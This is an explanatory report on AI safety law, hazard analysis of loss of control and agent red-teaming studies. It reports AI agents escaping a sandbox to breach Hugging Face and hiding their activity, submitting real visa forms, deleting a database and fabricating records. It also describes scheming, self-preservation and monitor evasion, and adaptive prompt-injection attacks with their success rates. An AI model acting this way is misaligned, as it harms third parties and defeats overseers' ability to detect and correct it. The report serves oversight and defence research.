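California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million (McKay, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). A compute threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

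A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights and handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. With each new model, the developer also publishes a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the bill's text from the California Legislature allows them to do so confidentially.

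The Assembly's analysis stresses that the bill sets no particular standard for any of this. The bill has force because another provision makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but it might penalise a company that left such a promise on its website but ignored it.

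The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already tried to use this provision. In September it argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's view that this may have broken the law. The attorney general would have to decide whether to bring a case. The law firm O'Melveny gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it, so a single fine of that size would matter mainly for the bad publicity.

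SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them without authority, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

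The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after discovery, or sooner if there is imminent danger of death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's open-records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, so it covers similar companies and requires similar publications, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, defined incidents more broadly and included a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk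 of critical harm. The amendments replaced this with a definition much like California's. Illinois has since passed a comparable law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

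- **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
- **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

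The companies also pledged to ensure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. This pledge more plainly covers an agent that breaks its limits without an attacker's help than most official security frameworks do. But the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

It originally had no dates either. The companies agreed on some in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

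| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company can meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not started work. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are also internal, so they may differ across the six companies.

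### Which rules would require a report

The breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing shows how these rules work in practice. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also notified law enforcement and other authorities.

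California did not require a report. At a hearing in August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The answer is less obvious under SB 53's provision on deception. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had concealed some of their activity. The provision excludes tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED reads that exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. The state could still have concluded that the event did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Experts would differ on that judgement, and the developer makes it first, when it decides whether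 to report.

The table shows what would happen if a developer had a similar incident in January 2027.

| Rule | Would the developer have to tell a government? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, on the state's reading | No death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | Its definition of an incident is close to California's |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, within five days for a company that signed the Code | The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the model |
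| EU rules on high-risk systems | No | Not yet in force, and a general-purpose model under test is not a high-risk system |
| White House Accord | No | Reports go to the company's own board committee |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Recommended | Voluntary |

The EU's rules are the only ones that would probably have required a report of the Hugging Face breach. Even that is open to dispute, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a product. The five-day reporting period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, so it may begin late if the developer does not monitor a test.

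When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may have clearer legal duties than the agent's developer. California requires companies to disclose certain breaches of personal data, so the company might have to notify its customers while the developer has no obligation to the state.

In October the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, a demand broader than any of these laws. It came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, which was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. Hoefer reports that none went through and that Anthropic informed the government itself. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's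 leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that their first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. A developer that ignored the demand would face no published penalty, but it would risk the administration's displeasure, which could hurt a company that wants federal contracts.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise federal reporting rules, or even guidance documents, that are at least as strict as its own. If it does, a company could meet California's reporting requirements by reporting to the federal government.

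### Voluntary or compulsory

One argument for voluntary commitments is that they can be agreed faster than laws. The Accord came about two months after the Hugging Face breach, whereas the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and will not apply parts of it until 2028. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The Accord leaves open whether its measures should later become law, so companies could find out which ones work before any become compulsory.

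Regulating too early also carries risks. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report with a dozen other contributors, accepts that premature rules can entrench ineffective policies but warns that delay can leave society exposed. It favours laws like SB 53, which let companies design their own safeguards but require them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives companies' reports under SB 53.

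Companies have disclosed several incidents without being legally required to, as Anthropic did with the visa applications. The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure, because the victim had already announced the breach. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it. Under a voluntary system, outsiders have no way to find out how many similar cases remain unreported.

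OpenAI has moved towards supporting compulsory rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to toughen a law it had once opposed. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

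Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have urged the Trump administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Supporters of mandatory rules also have to decide who should enforce them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, said oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026).

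A civilian agency may not be independent either. NIST's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House also has political ties to the industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This is a reason to want a legal duty that does not depend on the administration's goodwill, though it does not show that the donation influenced the Accord.

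There is a strong case for making incident reporting mandatory. A reporting requirement can't lock in a bad technique, because it doesn't specify how systems are built, and it would supply the evidence needed to write later rules. Mandatory technical standards are harder to justify while NIST's guidance on agents is unfinished.

### Who may audit

SB 53 requires a developer to describe any outside assessment but not to commission one. The EU's Code generally requires qualified independent evaluators to test models with systemic risk. A company may do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The Accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator but does not define who qualifies.

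Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could both keep the promise, one with a thorough examination and the other with a brief review by a firm that helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, public methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on auditors' work. She also wants each report to list what the auditor did not examine, so that customers do not mistake a narrow test for a general endorsement.

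Desai discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments. Her proposals would probably bring it business, and strict accreditation could shut out research groups that understand models well but have never gone through accreditation. Others in the audit industry see the same opportunity. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the AI certification company AIUC recently began offering a joint product that combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests suit agents better than an annual certificate because a developer may change the underlying model several times a year, but they also give auditors four rounds of paid work a year instead of one.

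Desai's point about scope holds regardless of her interests. The METR and Redwood Research investigators of the Hugging Face breach had deep technical knowledge and didn't need an accountant's licence. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and corrected the problem.

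An accounting firm would have more experience in judging how a company is run, but it might not understand how a model could mislead its monitors. Desai accepts that auditors need both kinds of expertise, which a mixed team could provide. The Accord's third layer is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, a question OpenAI excluded from the METR investigation. Unless the Accord's minimum standards specify what an auditor may examine, each company can negotiate the same restriction with the auditor it hires by 31 December.

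## Hazard analyses: reasoning about how control could be lost

Even an auditor with full access has to decide what to look for. Past incidents help, but they don't cover failures that haven't happened yet. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, so that engineers can fix weaknesses before they do. The aviation, nuclear and chemical industries have used it for decades. Researchers have recently applied it to AI, along with related methods from cybersecurity and intelligence work.

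### A proposal from cybersecurity

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It recommends defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that safety never depends on one alone. Its example is a 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. The accident defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. The paper also recommends making the layers independent, because extra layers help little if one event can defeat several at once.

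Ee and colleagues preferred cybersecurity to nuclear power as a model for AI. Most reactors follow a few well-studied designs, and operators can make them safe by shutting them down. AI systems change quickly, fail in many different ways and face people who search for their weaknesses, much as computer networks do. Cybersecurity specialists use several kinds of framework to deal with this variety, and Ee and colleagues adapted three of them.

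| Approach | How it works | What it can miss | Closest later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | List the activities every developer needs, such as oversight and monitoring, and use several independent measures for the most important | Particular threats | NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which ranks outcomes, and its unfinished control overlays |
| Lifecycle | Assign safety work to each stage, from planning and data collection to everyday operation | Work that cuts across stages, and what outsiders do with the model | The British Code, which runs from design to disposal, and OpenAI's call for safety documentation before training continues |
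| Threat-based | Catalogue the methods adversaries use and check the defences against each | Harm that involves no adversary | NIST's draft update on attacks against agents |

Others have since taken up parts of all three approaches, though not necessarily because of this proposal. The functional approach has probably progressed furthest. In 2023, NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000 cybersecurity controls had no equivalent for advanced AI, and Ee and colleagues asked NIST or an industry body to write one. The overlays are the closest equivalent so far. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had also asked to help, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It is at most a partial response because it focuses on the risk that AI could make cyberattacks easier.

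Ee and colleagues tried the first two approaches on the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. They found room for stronger risk governance, for release reviews tied to risk assessment results, and for monitoring and incident response after release. Developers' frameworks and the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA now address all three, at least on paper.

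The proposal is less helpful for loss of control because Ee and colleagues treat AI agents that act autonomously as a subset of malicious actors. This suits a model that deliberately works against its developer, but not the hypothetical invoice agent that altered a supplier's order to finish its task. A catalogue of attackers' methods would probably not include such a change. To anticipate it, an analyst has to examine how the agent, the staff and the company's rules interact.

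### Safety as a control problem

Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that could break, such as a valve that sticks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works well for predictable systems whose accidents are caused by broken parts. AI systems can cause harm even when every part works as intended.

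Barrett and colleagues use STAMP, an accident model associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. A controller gives commands to a process, receives feedback about it and uses that feedback to estimate its state. In a car, the driver is the controller, steering and braking are the commands, and the view of the road is the feedback. In thick fog, a driver with working brakes and normal reactions can still crash because the feedback comes too late.

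Carlucci and colleagues applied this kind of thinking to an imaginary AI developer whose staff use its most advanced model as a coding agent. They chose this setting because such an agent may be able to change the company's software and infrastructure, and perhaps the tools for training and testing later models. The imaginary company already protects its model weights, monitors its agents, reviews their code, restricts what they can reach and investigates incidents. The researchers used three methods to identify what could still go wrong.

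| Method | What it asks | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Does the published plan give every necessary task to someone? | Important tasks with no named owner |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How could a command be missing, wrong or badly timed? | Delays that make a correct command useless |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How could good safeguards weaken through everyday use? | Four ways that safety margins can shrink although nothing breaks |

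### Tasks without an owner

STECA starts from a document that describes how an organisation intends to run a system. AI developers do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote their own from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports and the law. For each command, they then listed which person or program gives it, what it affects and how the sender learns the result. Where the sources did not include this information, they recorded a gap instead of guessing.

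They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Companies describe their monitoring and access restrictions in some detail, but are much vaguer about who is in charge of them. The sources name nobody to do four things:

- maintain the policy on what the model may access;
- assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write the regular summaries that California requires;
- pause or restrict a model when confidence in it falls;
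- report incidents to the regulator.

The sources name an official who can approve temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but they name no one with equivalent authority to reduce a model's use.

These gaps are in the public record, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has filled them privately. Carlucci and colleagues therefore looked for further evidence that companies met or violated each requirement. They turned the unanswered cases into a list of things developers should disclose, which an auditor could use almost unchanged.

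### From hazards to scenarios

STPA has four steps. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, look for unsafe commands and work out what could cause them. Carlucci and colleagues began with six losses, including the loss of secret information and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. They then identified eight hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to those losses in bad circumstances:

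1. The agent has more permissions than its task needs.
2. Staff use its work without an effective independent check.
3. Only automated systems filter the warnings that reach people.
4. The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or its freedom to act.
5. The agent's task goes beyond what the company has shown it can do safely.
6. The agent acts faster than people can notice and intervene.
7. The agent influences the tests, monitoring or training data used to judge it.
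8. The company has come to depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

The first is a failure of least privilege, which most security frameworks cover. The sixth gets less attention. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, for example, sets no time limit.

The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security team oversees the work and can stop the agent or replace its output. A software engineer gives the agent instructions, sets its permissions and can also stop it. The agent changes the company's code, so it is both a controller and something that people have to control.

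For each command, the analysts asked whether harm could follow if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it should not have, gave it too early or too late, or ended it at the wrong moment. Stopping an agent that is working normally also counts as unsafe, because it can leave a job half finished or make staff less willing to act on the next alarm.

### An order to stop that comes too late

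One of the unsafe commands is an order to stop the agent that arrives after the damage is done. Carlucci and colleagues give two general causes, delayed feedback and slow procedures. The following example illustrates them with invented figures, except for the half-hour wait for human review, which they took from developers' published descriptions.

An engineer asks a coding agent to free up storage overnight. The agent works in short sessions, and a monitor checks each session after it ends. The agent misjudges which files are obsolete and deletes files that other teams still need, at a rate of 200 a minute.

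| Time | What happens | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent begins deleting the files | Nobody is watching the session live |
| 2:10 | The first session ends and the next begins. The monitor flags the first | Feedback starts ten minutes late |
| 2:40 | The alert reaches a reviewer on the safety team | The alert has waited in a queue |
| 2:45 | The reviewer decides that the agent must stop | Company policy does not say who may order this |
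| 3:15 | The reviewer finds a manager who approves, and the team stops the agent | Unclear responsibility has cost half an hour |

By 3:15 the agent had deleted 75 × 200 = 15,000 files. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would have found none, because the monitor flagged the right session, the reviewer made the right decision and the stop command worked.

Letting the reviewer stop an agent without asking anyone costs the company almost nothing, and the deletions then end at 2:45, after 9,000 files. If the company instead keeps the approval rule but installs live monitoring that alerts the reviewer within a minute, the agent runs for 36 minutes and deletes 7,200 files. With both changes, it runs for six minutes and deletes 1,200.

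Even six minutes is too long if the files are irreplaceable. For the sixth hazard, Carlucci and colleagues require that people be able to detect and stop an unsafe action faster than the agent can carry it out. If they cannot, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output. In this case, the company could keep every deleted file in a recoverable folder for a week, so that staff could undo the agent's mistake in the morning.

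The unclear responsibility in the example is realistic, because STECA found no named owner for some tasks, including the authority to pause a model. A deadline like OpenAI's 30-minute target is clearly better than a general statement that the company can pause a model, but it would not have saved the files in the example.

### Safeguards that wear away

A company could correct all these delays and still become less safe over the following year. Analysts use FRAM to look for this kind of decline by tracing how ordinary variations in one activity affect others. Carlucci and colleagues used it to model six activities, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting the company's rules, and found four patterns.

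**Safeguards can weaken together.** Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never detected a problem and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety. Suppose three independent checks each miss one problem in ten, so one in a thousand gets past all three. If each check weakens until it misses three in ten, 27 in a thousand get past all three. A company that examined only one check would see its miss rate triple, but the combined miss rate would have risen 27-fold.

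Switching to a new model can immediately make the monitoring out of date. The company tuned its alarms to the old model's behavior, and the new one may have different abilities and make different mistakes.

**Reviewers can end up judging an agent against its own earlier work.** The agent writes code, tests and documentation, which later reviewers use to decide what is normal. If the agent consistently overlooks one kind of flaw, its tests will probably overlook it too.

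**The agent's explanation can influence the reviewer.** A reviewer who first reads why a change is safe tends to check whether the code matches that explanation, instead of judging the code independently. Giving reviewers more time does not solve this, but having them read the code before the explanation might.

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone would reveal none of the problems the three methods found. They also say current regulation generally doesn't require the figures that would expose a slow decline. These include the share of activity a company monitors, the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence.

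This proposal is practical and would suit the auditors whom six companies promised to hire under the White House Accord. The time from alert to intervention can double in a year while the framework stays the same, and only a company that records that time will know.

### Warning signs from intelligence work

Hazard analysis examines a design, but someone also has to notice when a running system is moving towards a hazard. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a method for this in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. They borrow the method, "indications and warning", from intelligence agencies, which developed it during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements.

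Analysts first list the steps an enemy would probably take before an attack. Each step is an indicator, and evidence that the step is happening is an indication. For example, fuel deliveries to a border could be an indicator, and a satellite photograph of the fuel trucks would be an indication. Governments can agree in advance how to respond to each one, which saves time in a crisis.

IST drew up seven indicators for AI after four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, as well as interviews and two crisis exercises. The right-hand column is an inference about who would be best placed to notice each one.

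| Indicator | Meaning | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | The system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its instructions | The developer, by comparing tests with real use |
| Manipulation | It exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Users, and staff who review conversations |
| Deception | It creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | Anyone who can compare its reports with the logs |
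| Self-preservation | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | The operator who tries to stop or change it |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It seeks access, tools or help beyond its limits | The operator's security team, or an outsider whose system it contacts |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues a goal that resembles the intended one only in training | The organisation that uses it in a new setting |
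| Model and behaviour drift | Its good behaviour gradually deteriorates | Whoever keeps records over months |

Goal misgeneralisation is the least obvious hazard. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a program that learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the right. Similarly, a system for distributing humanitarian aid might learn to deliver quickly and neglect people who are hard to reach. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worry that such a failure could last a long time where there are few people to check the results.

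IST intends the method for AI companies, researchers and policymakers, but none of them can see all the evidence. Usually only the developer can inspect a model's internal workings, while the logs of an agent's actions may belong to thousands of customers. One firm might dismiss a strange request for access as a glitch, but if a hundred firms reported the same request from the same model, it would be a pattern. Somebody therefore has to combine the reports. A think tank can't demand companies' logs, so the US agencies that receive voluntary reports of control incidents are better placed to combine them, if companies send them.

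The method also has a scale of warning levels. At Level 0 there are no indications, and at Level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 means consistent patterns across several deployments, and Level 4 means widespread incidents. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread.

The levels overlap in practice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 and then fabricated records to hide it. As an isolated incident, this fits Level 2. But they find three indicators in the case, and the signs of Level 4 include both three indicators in a single case and measurable harm. Two officials could therefore respond very differently to the same evidence. One of the three indicators, self-preservation, is also open to doubt, since an agent can hide a mistake without trying to avoid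 a shutdown. IST takes no position on the current level.

Cold War analysts could compare their indicators with how armies had prepared for earlier wars, but no comparable record exists for a catastrophic loss of AI control. Nobody therefore knows which indicators matter most or how many false alarms they would cause. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that control could fail in ways they have not foreseen. They also warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that an agent may act before people can respond. The levels could help a government decide whether to tighten its rules over several months, but they are too slow to stop an agent.

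### Gaps without probabilities

None of these methods estimates how likely a loss of control is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make it a priority, but they do not present 5% as an estimate. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave their hazards unranked because a ranking would need data on how often things go wrong, which developers have not published. Leveson holds that the probability is unknowable, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters. If she is right, more disclosure would help companies find hazards but would never produce a reliable figure for the overall risk.

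A company can sometimes act without an estimate of how likely a hazard is. *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that in STAMP, the best response to a hazard is to redesign the system to eliminate it. Moving deleted files to a recoverable folder comes close to this for accidental deletions, and it is worth doing whether the agent makes the mistake once a week or once in ten years. Other measures are harder to justify without an estimate. Independent human review of every code change could take up much of an engineering team's time, and a manager will reasonably ask how much risk it removes, which hazard analysis can't answer.

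The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure from the same sources and find different hazards. They used a language model to generate about 250 detailed scenarios, which they checked, and another instance of the model to sort them into broader types. They describe the result as a possibly incomplete list of candidates.

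The choice of scenario matters even more. The six losses are all losses to the AI developer, such as lost revenue, reputation or legal standing. If the developer's agent altered another company's records, the analysis would count the harm mainly through lawsuits or bad publicity. The scope was limited in this way to keep the task manageable, but a regulator would need to start from losses to the public.

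A small firm would also get different results. At the invoice company, one administrator might do the work of the engineer, the safety team and the manager, so nobody would lose half an hour looking for permission to stop the agent. But if the administrator reads alerts only on Monday mornings, an agent that starts making wrong payments on Friday evening could continue for more than 60 hours. The firm could discover this in an afternoon by asking who can stop the agent, how that person would learn of a problem and how much damage the agent could do in the meantime.

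The methods are least certain to work for the systems that cause the most concern. Barrett and colleagues studied a single, simple control loop and left out groups of agents and systems that modify their own training. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it may miss an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid detection. *Unsafe at any AUC* leaves open whether STAMP will be useful for AI at all, because AI systems learn much of their behaviour from examples instead of following written procedures.

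Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that the hazards they describe occur at any real developer. Only the developers have the records needed to check, although measured rates of unwanted behaviour and the incidents of summer 2026 provide some outside evidence.

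## Controlled tests of agents and safeguards

Researchers measure how often agents misbehave by giving them tasks in a simulated office, bank or software project and counting the runs that go wrong. In some experiments an attacker tries to hijack the agent, while in others the researchers record whether the agent breaks the rules without interference.

### Hijacked agents

In January 2025, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, published an influential experiment, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated environments from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, an agent working on an ordinary task comes across material in which an attacker has hidden a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

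The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then designed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in one environment and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases in that test. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

Both measurements used the same model, and only the attacks changed. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence of security, because a determined attacker can change the attacks as the testers did.

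CAISI also warned against relying on averages. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, but both the success rate and the harm varied widely between tasks. An average gives a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as the theft of a user's files. A company should look mainly at the outcomes that would hurt it most.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger experiment, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, and the rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

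CAISI's 81% is the success rate of its best attack, while the competition's much lower rates include failed attempts by participants of all skill levels, so the figures are not directly comparable. Participants eventually found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Attacks also transferred between models. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models in 44% to 81% of cases, whereas attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A company that uses one developer's model to check another's gets less protection than it might expect, since the same hidden instruction may hijack both. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that resistance to hijacking did not consistently rise with capability, so the company cannot rely on buying the most capable model either.

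The closest recent parallel to the 2025 experiment is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which built web pages around more than 32,000 prompt injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites. Unchanged, the injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When software revised them after each failure, they succeeded 79% of the time on average, and 95% against the most vulnerable agent. The software received the exact reason for each failure. A real attacker might not have that information, but can often rent the same model and practise on it.

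Chen and colleagues also tested a safeguard, asking models to detect injections before an agent acted on them. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, but it wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. For an agent that read 1,000 harmless pages a day, that would mean about 140 false alarms, and staff would probably soon stop checking them. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only about 4% of harmless pages but missed more attacks. A small detector that the researchers trained had a better overall score than any of these models. It wrongly flagged about 1% to 7% of harmless pages, depending on the page format, but its training and test pages came from the same collection. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but obeyed the same injection while carrying out a task.

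The attacker's goal also affects how often an attack succeeds. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models in AgentDojo. Attacks with AgentDojo's usual goals succeeded on the first attempt in 0% to 2.2% of cases, depending on the model, while attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's own task succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4%. For example, the invoice company's agent might refuse to send money to a stranger but miss an attack that makes it pay the right supplier the wrong amount.

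Models have improved against known attacks. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injections significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Buyers should still ask whether a developer's tests included attacks designed for the new model.

### Predicting loss of control

An agent that resists every attacker can still break its limits on its own. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from short, cheap tests. They borrowed the idea from criminology that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak supervision. They divided their three factors for AI models into 13 aspects, which they measured with 29 tasks.

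| Factor | Aspects | One of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, telling people what they want to hear | Researchers add a threat to the model's survival to a dilemma and count how often it changes its answer |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyberattack skills, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model repairs faults in real software |
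| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, hiding its abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage of monitoring | The model says whether a program in its environment is monitoring it |

Each aspect receives a score from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues average the scores within each factor and multiply the three averages:

*LoC* = *M* × *C* × *E*

*LoC* is the loss-of-control score, *M* is motive, *C* is capability and *E* is evasion. A model that scores 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.5 for evasion has an overall score of 0.14. An equally capable model that scores 0.2 for motive and 0.3 for evasion has an overall score of 0.042, less than a third as much. Multiplying the factors reflects the assumption that loss of control requires all three, so a model that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. The overall score is not a probability, so 0.14 does not mean that a model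 will fail 14% of the time.

Huang and colleagues scored 13 models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ten from Chinese developers. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. To check whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers ran the models through 400 longer simulations (20 scenarios with 20 variations each). The scenarios covered agents that expand their own abilities without permission, undermine rival agents, pursue hidden goals or work with other agents to get around restrictions. A run counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

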